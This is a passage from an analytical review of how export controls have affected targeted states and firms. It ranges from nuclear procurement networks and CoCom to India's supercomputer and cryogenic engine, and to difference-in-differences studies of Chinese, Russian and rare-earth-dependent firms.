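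Montgomery (2005) was more skeptical, arguing in *Ringing in Proliferation* that buyers lacked the necessary tacit knowledge. In a technical review, he found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly. Kemp agrees about Khan's customers, who he says received incomplete instructions for a troublesome machine. He makes an exception for Iraq and South Africa, which had competent help from experienced German engineers.

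Libya is the clearest example of how little a buyer could gain. When Muammar Qaddafi gave up the nuclear program in December 2003, much of the equipment was still in crates. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, compares Libya with Iraq in *Unclear Physics* (2016) and attributes Libya's failure largely to weak state institutions. Controls had made Libya depend on a smuggler, and the state lacked the organization to use what he sold.

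Controls also gave governments legal grounds and opportunities to stop shipments. In 1999 Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship and, according to Ellis, found missile parts and blueprints in 148 crates labeled as water purification machinery. The likely destination was Pakistan. Braun and Chyba describe how authorities stopped metal tubes in Egypt that were bound for North Korea's centrifuge program. In October 2003 officials seized centrifuge parts for Libya from a ship in an Italian port. Each seizure delayed the buyer and cost it money, though nobody knows how many other shipments arrived.

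Arnold (2017) argues in *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* that these networks adapt to controls, while policymakers usually react after the fact. A control may therefore raise a buyer's costs sharply at first and less later, unless governments keep changing it.

The overall effect of controls depends on how much time the network saves its customers. Suppose controls delay one state by five years, but the network it builds saves three other states two years each. Those savings total six years, one more than the original delay. If the network saves each state only six months, the total is a year and a half. The findings of Montgomery and Kemp suggest that Khan's customers usually saved little time. A network that sold a simpler machine, or sent experienced engineers with it, could save its customers much more.

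### Losing sight of a program

Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume shows how often intelligence services missed centrifuge programs. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but the United States learned of it only 34 years later, when Russian officials disclosed it. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American analysts confidently reported that China had no centrifuge technology, although Chinese scientists had been developing it since 1961.

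The record was somewhat better for buyers on the black market. Foreign intelligence agencies had discovered Iran's program by January 1991, within about six years of its start. Libya's program went unnoticed for about 16 years, and the United States eventually learned about it mostly by watching Libya's dealings with Khan. In Kemp's view, Khan harmed his customers by selling them a poor design and by exposing them to the governments that were following him.

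If a control leads a state to build instead of buy, the loss of visibility can outweigh the delay, as in the model of hidden programs. That loss also undermines catch-all rules, because an exporter has no reason to suspect a buyer whose weapons program nobody has noticed. Kemp's list probably understates the problem, since it can't include programs that are still secret.

Still, finding a program is not enough to stop it. Britain knew what Pakistan was buying in 1976, and Pakistan built its weapon anyway. Losing sight of a program matters most if other governments would have used the information to negotiate, attack or impose a well-targeted control.

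### Iraq after the Osirak strike

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), uses Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no organized weapons program before the strike and that Saddam Hussein started one in response. The strike also pushed Iraq toward enrichment, which was harder and took longer than getting plutonium from a reactor. The secret program was very inefficient, but within ten years it brought Iraq close to being able to build a weapon. Foreign governments learned of its centrifuge work only after the 1991 Gulf War.

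Supporters of the strike can reply that Osirak might have given Iraq plutonium sooner. Even if Braut-Hegghammer is right, though, the case is weak evidence about the effects of trade controls. Unlike a refused export license, an air raid shows a government that an enemy is willing to attack it, which gives it a reason to want a deterrent. Iraq was also at war with Iran at the time, so it had other reasons to want stronger weapons.

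Suppliers also did not effectively cut Iraq off after the strike. During the 1980s it bought machine tools, materials and expertise from Western companies, and suppliers did not agree on controls for most of these dual-use goods until 1992. Iraq's secret program grew partly because the country could still import, so Iraq is a poor example of how a state responds when it is denied technology.

Syria did not rebuild after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. Kemp argues this was because North Korea had supplied the reactor and Syria could not replace it. Iraq, by contrast, had scientists in 1981 who could start again by another route.

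## Case histories of machine tools, supercomputers, rocket engines and satellites

Controls on machine tools, computers, rocket engines and satellites provide more evidence than controls on nuclear weapons technology. Nuclear weapons programs are few and secret, but outsiders could often buy or inspect the other products that excluded states made.

### CoCom's growing lists

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw three lessons from CoCom, the Cold War group that withheld technology from the Soviet bloc: its control lists grew, the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway, and the controls divided the allies.

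Several reasons have been given for the growth of the export control list. Military and civilian technology were hard to separate, especially after American officials shifted their focus in the 1970s from products to the know-how for making them. The Defense Department listed fifteen broad areas of critical technology, including software and computer networks. The United States also added restrictions to punish Soviet behavior, such as the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Members of Congress publicized cases in which Western goods had helped the Soviet army, so officials found it safer to keep an item on the export control list than to remove it. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere.

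CoCom's lists seem to have grown and shrunk with East–West tension, rather than simply growing with age. Members cut them sharply in 1954 and 1958, and Lind and Mastanduno think the narrower embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s. Members cut the lists again in 1990, as the Cold War was ending.

A longer list gives exporters more reason to ask for exceptions. By the 1970s CoCom was granting thousands a year, though détente may explain this equally well. In one case the Nixon administration let an American firm sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. Some members sold listed goods without asking. When the United States tried in the early 1980s to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, their governments told them to ignore the American rules and fulfill their contracts.

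The Soviet Union also stole technology it couldn't buy. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

### Why Soviet computers stayed behind

Even with all this access, the Soviet Union did not catch up with the United States. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and over ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Soviet copies of IBM mainframes reached customers seven to eight years after the originals. These figures compare when each country first delivered equivalent products, and the CIA thought the gap would be several years wider if it took quality and quantity into account.

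The agency listed nine causes of the lag, including rigid planning, secrecy between institutes and production quotas that led managers to neglect quality. Export controls were not among them. A memory factory in Yerevan shows why access alone was not enough. A Japanese company built it and handed it over in December 1976, along with documents for building more. In its first 18 months the factory produced less than 5 percent of its capacity because of poor-quality Soviet metals. The Japanese company had meanwhile stopped making that kind of memory.

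Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) reports that the Soviet Union had a working stored-program computer in 1951, two years after Britain, and was the third country to put a computer into serial production. It then had little contact with the Western industry, partly by choice. It restricted its own specialists' travel. Its military did not push hard for better machines, though Goodman thinks it could have had more powerful computers before 1964 if it had demanded them.

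Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, add that the gap did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 or after it tightened them again ten years later. They attribute the gap mainly to the Soviet system. But the relaxation was only partial, so it is weak evidence of how free trade would have affected the gap.

These arguments suggest that the Soviet Union would have lagged even without controls, but they don't show that the controls had no effect. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If so, access to Western technology gained the Soviets about six years, and better enforcement could have preserved much of the American lead. But the department wanted stricter controls, and its officials disagreed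 on the numbers. Lind and Mastanduno also cite Maurice Mountain, who directed the department's export control work and in 1978 put the lead in electronics at only two to five years. He credited the controls with only part of that lead.

The Soviet economy probably explains most of Russia's continuing weakness in chips, while the controls of the 1980s may have added a few years to the gap in particular products. Asia Times blames the controls, and an industry that misses a decade of learning may struggle to recover. But Russian companies could import much more freely for about twenty years after CoCom ended in 1994, and they still didn't catch up.

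The CIA thought that high-priority military and civilian projects had enough computers despite the delay, and that the shortages fell on other users. It expected the military to suffer mainly in applications that needed very fast machines, such as missile defense.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Controls on a single machine are easier to assess than controls on a whole industry. In 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor, the Soviet Union was looking for Japanese milling machines that could cut very quiet submarine propellers. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, but Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, supplied the machines anyway, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the computer controls for them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* reports that both companies obtained licenses by understating what the equipment could do. Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*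 dates the $17 million transaction to 1983 and 1984, so the control delayed the Soviet Union by three or four years at most, and it would have spent part of that time waiting for delivery anyway.

Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. One violation thus encouraged another, as in Gheorghe's account of competing nuclear suppliers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, a Norwegian investigation found that several other Western companies had also been involved in Soviet efforts to get military technology.

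How much the machines helped is uncertain. American defense officials at first blamed them for quieter Soviet submarines. But the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* notes that US authorities later contradicted one another on whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The Soviets also had help from John Walker, an American naval officer who had been selling them secrets since the late 1960s.

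Estimates of the cost to the United States vary just as widely. In 1987 the Pentagon gave a figure of at least $1 billion, while Goswami, in an essay for the Takshashila Institution, cites a Defense Department estimate of $30 billion. It is hard to judge the sale's effect from either figure without knowing how noisy the submarines would otherwise have been.

### India's supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. Washington refused the model India had asked for and later approved a less powerful one, which Indian forecasters had by the end of the decade. Accounts of the episode differ, and each is partly right. Indian accounts usually say that the United States refused, as does C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by the center that built India's alternative, while an account published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial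 development agency, describes delays.

India decided in 1987 to build its own machine and set up C-DAC the following year. The center aimed for a peak speed of a billion calculations per second, roughly twice that of the Cray that India had been refused. It reached that goal with the PARAM 8000, which it delivered in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work. Forecasters could not have switched to the PARAM immediately, because it divided its work among many processors and they would have had to rewrite programs designed for a Cray.

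The project succeeded quickly because India didn't have to make the hardest parts. The PARAM 8000 used processors from the British company Inmos, and later models used American ones. India had developed its own system for connecting and programming processors, but still depended on foreign chips.

C-DAC had sold 30 machines by the time Cray returned to the Indian market, seven years after the refusal. Four of them went abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. The center's director worried that imports would now hurt the young industry, which is consistent with the control having protected it. In 1998 C-DAC unveiled a machine a hundred times as fast as the one it had first aimed to build. Japan alone had at least two faster machines, although Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) called C-DAC's the second-fastest in Asia.

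Americans disagreed about whether the policy had worked. After a later Cray sale to India collapsed, an official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for American business and for nonproliferation. Gary Milhollin, the lawyer who had investigated India's heavy water, thought the policy was vindicated because India had been forced to build its own computer. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints both comments. Milhollin's view makes sense if the purpose was to make India spend time and money, but not if it was to keep India from having a supercomputer at all.

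### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept extremely cold. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines do, so it suits the upper stage of a rocket that lifts heavy communications satellites. India's space agency, ISRO, began its own cryogenic engine program in 1986 but, according to The Wire, set it aside to work with a foreign partner. In January 1991, ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space agency's commercial arm, for engines and the knowledge to make them.

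The United States objected that the deal violated the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and in May 1992 it imposed sanctions on both agencies. Russia suspended the contract in October 1993, as The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) recounts. Under a new deal, it sold India seven engines but no know-how.

India started its own engine project in 1994. The engine failed on its first flight, in April 2010, and succeeded on January 5, 2014, when it put a 1,982-kilogram satellite into orbit. The Parliament of India (2014) heard that India was the sixth country to master the technology. Frontline, an Indian magazine, reports that ISRO's engineers blamed the refusal for the twenty years the project took.

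The refusal probably explains only part of that time. According to The Space Review, other countries took about eight to ten years to develop such engines. India took twice as long, although it had Russian engines to study. Frontline's *Russian route* describes the Indian engine as modeled entirely on the Russian one, and some drawings had arrived before the cutoff. The missing lessons from Russia could have delayed India by several years compared with a completed transfer, but they don't explain why India was so much slower than countries that developed their own engines.

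Causes other than export controls also slowed India's cryogenic rocket engine project. In 1994 Indian police arrested its head, Nambi Narayanan, on spying charges that the courts later found to be false. Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* calls this a major setback. The Russian engines also made the Indian one less urgent, because India could launch with them from 2001. But the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) restricted parts and materials as well as know-how, so India may have worked under harder conditions than the countries that developed cryogenic engines earlier.

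The control did little to stop the missiles it targeted. Fueling a cryogenic engine takes too long for a weapon that must be ready at short notice, and Ghoshal, in *India's GSLV Mark III*, points out that India was already building long-range missiles with solid fuel. In April 2012 it tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometers, almost two years before the engine's first successful flight. If the control slowed the missile program, it did so indirectly, by using up engineers and money. FlightGlobal reported that India was devoting almost half of its 1995–96 space budget to the rocket that needed the engine.

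India did gain a lasting capability. In 2017 it flew a larger rocket with a new cryogenic engine of its own design, and in 2023 that rocket launched a spacecraft that landed on the Moon. Goswami's essay credits the MTCR restrictions with helping India become a low-cost launch provider, but India built much of that reputation with an older rocket that has no cryogenic engine.

### Satellite controls and China's space program

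After several Chinese rockets failed in the 1990s, American satellite makers advised the Chinese on the causes. The resulting scandal led Congress to move commercial satellites to the list of controlled weapons, effective March 1999. A foreign satellite with even one listed American part then needed US permission for export, and the US government stopped approving launches on Chinese rockets. China's main rockets had already become much more reliable by then, so ending the approvals came too late to prevent that improvement.

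Lind and Mastanduno report that US firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, and they blame the controls for encouraging foreign companies to avoid American parts. The controls are probably not the only cause of the decline. European manufacturers were merging into larger companies, and satellite orders fell after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000. With fewer orders, a few contracts could change market shares considerably.

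The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space and its predecessor sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005 on, for customers in China and elsewhere. The satellites did contain some controlled components, however. In 2013 the US government penalized an American company that had supplied them, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. The following year the United States moved most commercial satellites back to a less restrictive export control list but kept the ban on exports to China.

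Europe gained most of what American firms lost. China gained access to some European satellites but lost launch business, because it had launched about two dozen American-built satellites in the 1990s and most communications satellites still contained American parts. It developed its own large communications satellite and sold one to Nigeria. That satellite reached orbit in 2007 and failed 18 months later. In this market, the control seems to have hurt both the United States and China, at least for the first decade.

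In 1992 the Chinese government approved a program leading to a space station, before either the satellite controls or the 2011 law in which Congress barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China. Russia also sold China spaceflight equipment and training in the 1990s. Supporters of the view that exclusion backfires still often cite the station, because the United States kept China out of the International Space Station and China then built its own. China launched the first module in April 2021 and completed the basic structure in late 2022.

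Exclusion may still have affected the program. A Chinese official said in 2007 that China hoped to join the international station, and if it had been admitted, it might have spent less on a station of its own. It is harder to argue that exclusion caused much delay. One well-documented setback was the 2017 failure of the heavy rocket China needed to launch the modules, which grounded the rocket for more than two years.

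### What made the difference

The table compares the cases on four conditions that could explain their results.

| Case | Other sellers | Target's skills | Length of control | Pace of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | Few legal ones, much theft | Strong science, weak industry | 1949–94 | Very fast |
| Soviet propeller machines | France, then Japan | Enough to use the machines | 3 to 4 years before evasion | Slow |
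| Indian supercomputer | Many for processors | Strong in software | About 7 years | Fast |
| Indian rocket engine | Russia for engines, nobody for know-how | Strong in rockets, new to cryogenics | Over 20 years | Slow |
| Chinese satellites and spaceflight | Europe and Russia | Strong in rockets | Since 1999 | Moderate |

Foreign availability seems to best explain how quickly excluded states responded. India needed about four years to build a supercomputer from imported processors, and about twenty to build a rocket engine whose makers would not share their know-how. Engine technology changed much more slowly than computing, which should have made it easier to catch up. The comparison is imperfect because a rocket engine is also harder to test, and a failure destroys the launch.

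Once a state has obtained a technology, skills matter most. The Soviet Union had far more access to Western computing than CoCom intended, but its factories could not make good use of it, so better controls might have changed little. The same leak could help a country with capable manufacturers catch up quickly. Counting every smuggled item as an equal failure of control would obscure this difference.

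How long a control has been in place has no consistent effect on how well it works. Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls weaken over time, and CoCom from the 1960s to the 1980s fits that pattern. But the refusal to share cryogenic know-how stayed effective for two decades, probably because very few countries had the knowledge and those that did gained little by selling it.

When a technology advances quickly, stolen designs soon become obsolete, as the Yerevan memory factory did. But ordinary commercial products also soon exceed the limits on a control list, and officials then have to raise the limits or restrict goods that are on sale everywhere. When a technology advances slowly, a single leak can be useful for decades. The Russian engine that India copied came from a 1960s design for the Soviet Moon program and was still good enough in 2014.

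## Studies of firms cut off from imports

A control usually affects some companies and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups to study its effects. They can't do this for India's rocket engine, because there was no second Indian program that could import what it needed, so nobody can say how much sooner India would have had the engine without the control.

### How the comparisons work

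Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in firms that a control affected, then subtract the change in similar firms that it did not affect. Suppose affected firms filed 10 patents a year per 100 firms before a control and 30 afterward, while unaffected firms went from 10 to 25. The affected firms would presumably have gained 15 patents anyway, so researchers attribute only the other 5 to the control.

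The affected firms tripled their patents and ended up with 20 percent more than the unaffected firms. Researchers often express such a difference as a percentage of the starting level, here 50 percent, but that figure is easy to misread.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the control. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups changed at similar rates before the control began. The method also can't show whether the country as a whole gained. If affected firms hired engineers away from unaffected ones, patents would rise in one group and fall in the other, and the calculation would count both changes as extra innovation.

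### The 2007 rule on exports to China

Liu and colleagues applied this method to the American rule of 2007, which required a license for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The final version covered 59 product categories, after officials dropped 18 from the draft. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in any of the 59 categories before 2007 with firms that had imported goods in some of the 18 dropped categories but none of the 59. It covers about 10,000 manufacturers between 2000 and 2013.

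The estimates adjust for lasting differences between firms, for anything that affected a whole county in a given year, and for each firm's earlier growth and research. The table shows the main results as changes relative to the comparison firms. The last column gives these changes as percentages of the average level before 2007.

| Outcome | Share of firms with any, in an average year before 2007 | Change in that share, in percentage points | Change in the amount |
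|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 | +30.4% |
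| Domestic suppliers' applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +4.4 | +361% |

The last row covers a separate set of firms. It compares Chinese companies that sold controlled products to the affected importers with companies that sold dropped products to the comparison firms. The 361 percent increase is large mainly because the suppliers had previously filed few related patent applications. It amounts to about 7 more applications a year per 100 suppliers.

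The importers' percentages are misleading in a similar way. Related patents rose by a higher percentage than other patents, but from a much lower level, so roughly four-fifths of the importers' additional applications were on other subjects. Most of the response therefore went beyond copying the missing inputs, perhaps because firms redesigned their products to do without those inputs.

The share of importers doing R&D rose sharply within two years, and the share filing patents stayed higher for at least six years. Firms that had never done R&D responded about as much as those that had, but firms with earlier patents increased their patenting more. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning how to patent may have a fixed cost.

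However, the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison firms, with no clear change in profits or employment. Their additional research had not made up for the lost inputs by 2013.

### How reliable the estimates are

The 89.5 percent fall in American imports is probably too large an estimate of the controls' effect. By definition, the comparison firms had imported no controlled goods before 2007, so their imports of these goods could not fall. The affected firms had all imported some, and many would have stopped anyway, for example because they already had the machine they needed.

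Suppose every firm has a 10 percent chance of importing a controlled machine in any year, whatever the rules. Firms that imported one at least once in the seven years before 2007 will have done so in 19 percent of those years, on average, but in only 10 percent of later years, so their imports will fall by almost half even without any control.

Liu and colleagues also compared products instead of firms, which largely avoids this problem. Converted to percentages in the same way, those estimates imply that imports from the United States fell by a little over 40 percent and imports from all countries by about half. Both estimates are weakly significant, partly because there are just 77 products to compare. The rule evidently reduced trade, but it is unclear by how much.

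The percentages for R&D and patents have a different weakness. Most firms had neither in a typical year, and a logarithm, the usual tool for measuring percentage changes, doesn't exist for zero. The study instead uses the inverse hyperbolic sine,

asinh(y) = log(y + √(y² + 1))

which behaves like a logarithm for large values and equals zero when y is zero. Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth showed in *Logs with Zeros?* (2024) that percentages calculated this way depend on the units of measurement. Recording R&D in yuan instead of thousands of yuan could change the 49.1 percent even though the firms had spent exactly the same amount. The changes in the share of firms don't have this problem. They suggest a real but more modest response, with about 4 more firms in every 100 doing R&D and 3 more filing patents.

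The rule may not have caused the response. Officials used military usefulness as their first criterion for choosing the 18 dropped products, so the choice was not random. The controlled list includes many computer-controlled machine tools, telecommunications equipment and jet engines, while the dropped list includes textile machinery, laboratory reagents and measuring instruments. Firms that bought controlled goods may have been in industries with different prospects from those of firms that bought dropped goods.

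To address this, Liu and colleagues paired affected firms with comparison firms of similar size, productivity, research activity and growth. The import and patent results held up, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

The study also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison firms whose earlier history resembles that of the affected firms. The estimated effects on innovation remained positive, but many lost statistical significance. The increase in related patents was the most robust result. The method needs complete records for every firm, which cut the sample by about two-thirds. The original method's estimates were similarly imprecise on that smaller sample. The loss of significance therefore shows only that the original results depend on a large sample, not that they were wrong.

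Government support is the most plausible alternative explanation. In 2006, a year before the rule, China adopted a long-term science plan that singled out advanced machine tools, mobile communications and large aircraft for state funding. These industries overlap heavily with the controlled list. If the plan helped the affected firms more than the comparison firms, the study's estimate of the American rule's effect would include some of the plan's effect.

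Liu and colleagues do not test for subsidies directly. Their county adjustment removes the effect of local programs that help all firms equally, and the results barely change when they allow for ownership, industry concentration, tariffs and trade flows. These adjustments would not remove the effect of a national program for particular industries. Private firms account for almost all of the measured response. This is weak evidence against the subsidy explanation, because state-owned firms often have better access to government money, but the sample has too few state-owned firms to show how they responded. A subsidy could also be part of the rule's effect, if the Chinese government funded an industry because the United States had restricted its supplies.

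### Patents and working products

More patents and R&D don't necessarily mean better products. Chinese firms had strong financial reasons to report both. From 2008, a tax reform gave lower rates to firms whose R&D exceeded a certain share of sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen et al., 2021) estimates that about a quarter of the R&D those firms reported was other spending relabeled as R&D. Relabeling would distort the comparison only if the affected firms had more opportunity or reason to do it than other firms, which is possible if more of them were in industries that qualified.

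The patent data include utility models, a lesser kind of patent that China grants without a full examination. As a check, Liu and colleagues counted only invention patents that examiners later granted, and these also increased after 2007. Examiners should reject an application that copies a foreign patent, so plain copying is unlikely to explain the result. A granted patent is evidence that an idea was new, but it doesn't show that a factory could make the product reliably or that anyone bought it. The study has no data on whether the firms succeeded in replacing the controlled goods.

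The results for suppliers need more caution than those for importers. The tax invoices that link suppliers to customers begin in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that firms had the same suppliers before 2007. A company that learned to make a controlled product after the rule, and won customers that way, would count as an existing supplier, which would exaggerate the response.

The comparison suppliers also made different products, so even without the rule they had less reason to file patents related to the controlled goods. If every supplier had patented more in its own field, related patents would still have risen mainly among the suppliers of controlled goods. The two groups' total patents did not differ significantly, which fits this explanation. But the rise in related patents began in 2007, as expected if the rule caused it.

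Finally, most of the controlled goods were not at the technological frontier. The rule applied to items that American firms could previously send to China without a license, because the government had not considered them sensitive enough to control. The product categories include machine tools, portable computers, ball bearings and hydraulic fluid. Chinese firms could plausibly improve on such goods, or design around them, within a few years. This is weak evidence of how quickly they could replace the most advanced chips, which require many specialized inputs at once.

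### Cotton spinning under Napoleon

An older case shows more clearly how losing imports can build up an industry. During the Napoleonic Wars, fighting and blockades disrupted British trade with the French Empire, much more in some regions than in others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that regions that became better protected from British competition increased their capacity for mechanized cotton spinning more than regions that remained exposed.

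Regions that had gained spinning capacity for this reason were still doing more mechanized spinning long after the wars, and their industry produced more value per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, though not later. In an earlier version of the paper, Juhász also reports that France and Belgium, both in the empire until its fall, had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than Continental countries that had not had this protection.

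This is good evidence that temporary protection can have lasting effects, because the wars disrupted trade for reasons unrelated to how promising each region's cotton industry was. But the French mainly lost access to British yarn and cloth. They already knew how to build spinning machines, although Britain banned the export of its own. A similar case today would be a country that loses access to foreign chips but can still get the equipment for making them, whereas supply controls often withhold the equipment too.

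### Rare earths and the firms that used them

The rare-earth crisis of 2010 tested whether firms innovate to use less of a scarce input, as the theory of directed innovation predicts. China produced 98 percent of the world's mined rare earths in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent, and prices of individual rare earths rose 10- to 45-fold.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by how much rare earth it used and how hard those elements were to replace. They then counted patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. A Korean company, for instance, cited the price increase in a patent for a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet.

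Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had 7.4 percent more such patents after 2010. The estimate adjusts for the industry's total patents, so it doesn't just reflect a general increase in innovation. In China, where rare earths remained plentiful, exposed industries showed no clear increase. This contrast makes it less likely that a worldwide trend, such as demand for electric cars, explains the result.

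Exports and productivity also grew faster in the more exposed industries outside China. For each standard deviation of exposure, annual export growth rose by 0.35 percentage points relative to less exposed industries in the same country. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found more patents but slightly lower sales. Because the export and productivity results only compare industries, they don't show that the restrictions made any country richer. In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, innovation makes up for nearly all of the losses of countries other than China.

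The surge in patents disappeared after China lifted its export quotas in 2015. By then firms had less reason to use rare earths sparingly, and investors had less reason to fund new sources. New mines were slow to open, and the owner of Mountain Pass, the main American mine, went bankrupt. The innovation had reduced the harm from the shortage but had not ended the dependence on China that caused it. China still dominated rare-earth processing and was able to restrict exports again in April 2025.

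Foreign firms could still buy rare earths at a high price, and they needed only small quantities. But a firm that can't buy an advanced machine at any price can't adapt by using it more sparingly.

Firms may also innovate before anyone cuts them off. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Flynn and co-authors, who found that rising political risk abroad leads American industries to innovate more and import less from the risky countries. This supports the idea that controls can affect firms before they are imposed, although the study measures general political risk rather than the threat of a supply control.

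### Losses in Russia after 2022

Russia fared much worse after it invaded Ukraine. Western governments banned exports of goods that had made up 36 percent of Russia's prewar imports by value. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines data on these bans with Russian customs records and the accounts of more than two million firms.

Russia's imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55 percent relative to other imports. Its imports of the same goods from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by almost 150 percent. Nearly all of this increase came from goods made elsewhere and rerouted through these countries, with very little from switching to goods made there. About two-thirds of the increase consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries. Even with this rerouting, Russia's total imports of the banned goods were down 27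 percent through 2023.

Firms that had relied on these imports lost about 14 percent of their revenue compared with other Russian firms. The loss was about 20 percent in science and technology, and firms that had done military-related work for the government also suffered. Egorov and colleagues found no sign that competitors or new companies made up for the lost output. The total value of government contracts won by the affected firms was also 31 percent lower, so the state does not seem to have compensated them with extra orders.

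It is hard to isolate the effect of the import bans in wartime. Egorov and colleagues adjust for shocks to each industry and for sanctions aimed at particular firms. But companies that depended on Western suppliers may also have lost Western customers, bank services or technical support, and some of the resulting harm could appear in the estimates as an effect of the bans.

The Russian and Chinese results are less contradictory than they seem. In 2007 a single country restricted exports to China of a limited set of goods, mainly for military uses, while 35 countries sanctioned Russia after 2022. China also had a much larger manufacturing base than Russia. Egorov and colleagues measured only two years of output and did not measure innovation, so their results don't rule out that Russian firms were starting research that could prove useful later. Even if they were, a two-year loss of output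 can matter a great deal to a country at war.

### Chinese firms on the Entity List

The American controls since 2019 have relied heavily on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's register of foreign companies and organizations that exporters can't supply without a license. For most Chinese firms on the list, officials refuse the license by default. The bureau never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018, but it has since averaged about 140 a year.

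In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare listed firms with similar firms not yet on the list. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, and most of these effects persisted. It had no significant effect on solvency, a measure of whether a firm can pay its debts. The researchers, who work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, conclude that the controls shrink Chinese firms but on average don't put them out of business.

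The conclusion about survival is weaker than the one about size. The sample includes only listed firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing, so it excludes any that failed sooner. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough data. The firms' losses may also overstate the loss to the country, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether listed firms moved business to new companies under other names. If a listed firm transfers half its sales to an unlisted affiliate, its own revenue falls by half but the group's total stays the same.

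Researchers disagree about whether putting companies on the US Entity List increases innovation. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the Entity List increased both patent applications and R&D. Albertson and colleagues cite several other studies with similar results, including one that found more innovation in companies that were not on the Entity List but belonged to the same business groups as companies that were. Other researchers have found no increase in R&D, or a decline in both the number and the quality of patents.

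Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of companies. Publicly traded companies can raise money more easily than small private firms, so they may be better able to pay for research after losing a supplier. There is also no obvious comparison group like the products officials dropped in 2007. The bureau chooses firms partly because they work on important technologies, and the Chinese government may support them for the same reason. One study that Albertson and colleagues cite found that Chinese subsidies work better for firms the bureau has listed, because investors take the listing as a sign that the firm matters. Subsidies would then be part of the response to the control, but this also makes it harder to say what the firms would have done without subsidies.

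### Who gains the lost sales

Crosignani and co-authors (2024), whose results Albertson and colleagues summarize, found that American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese firms also stopped selling to other Chinese customers. The suppliers lost market value, profits and employees. The Chinese firms made up for the loss of American suppliers by finding new ones in China and other countries. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 58 percent fall in revenue, unless the new suppliers' products were inferior or the fall had other causes.

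American exporters can lose sales in other markets too. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 paper published by the US Census Bureau, examines the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected firms later exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. An exporter that shrinks may have less to spend on research, but the paper does not show whether foreign competitors pulled ahead.

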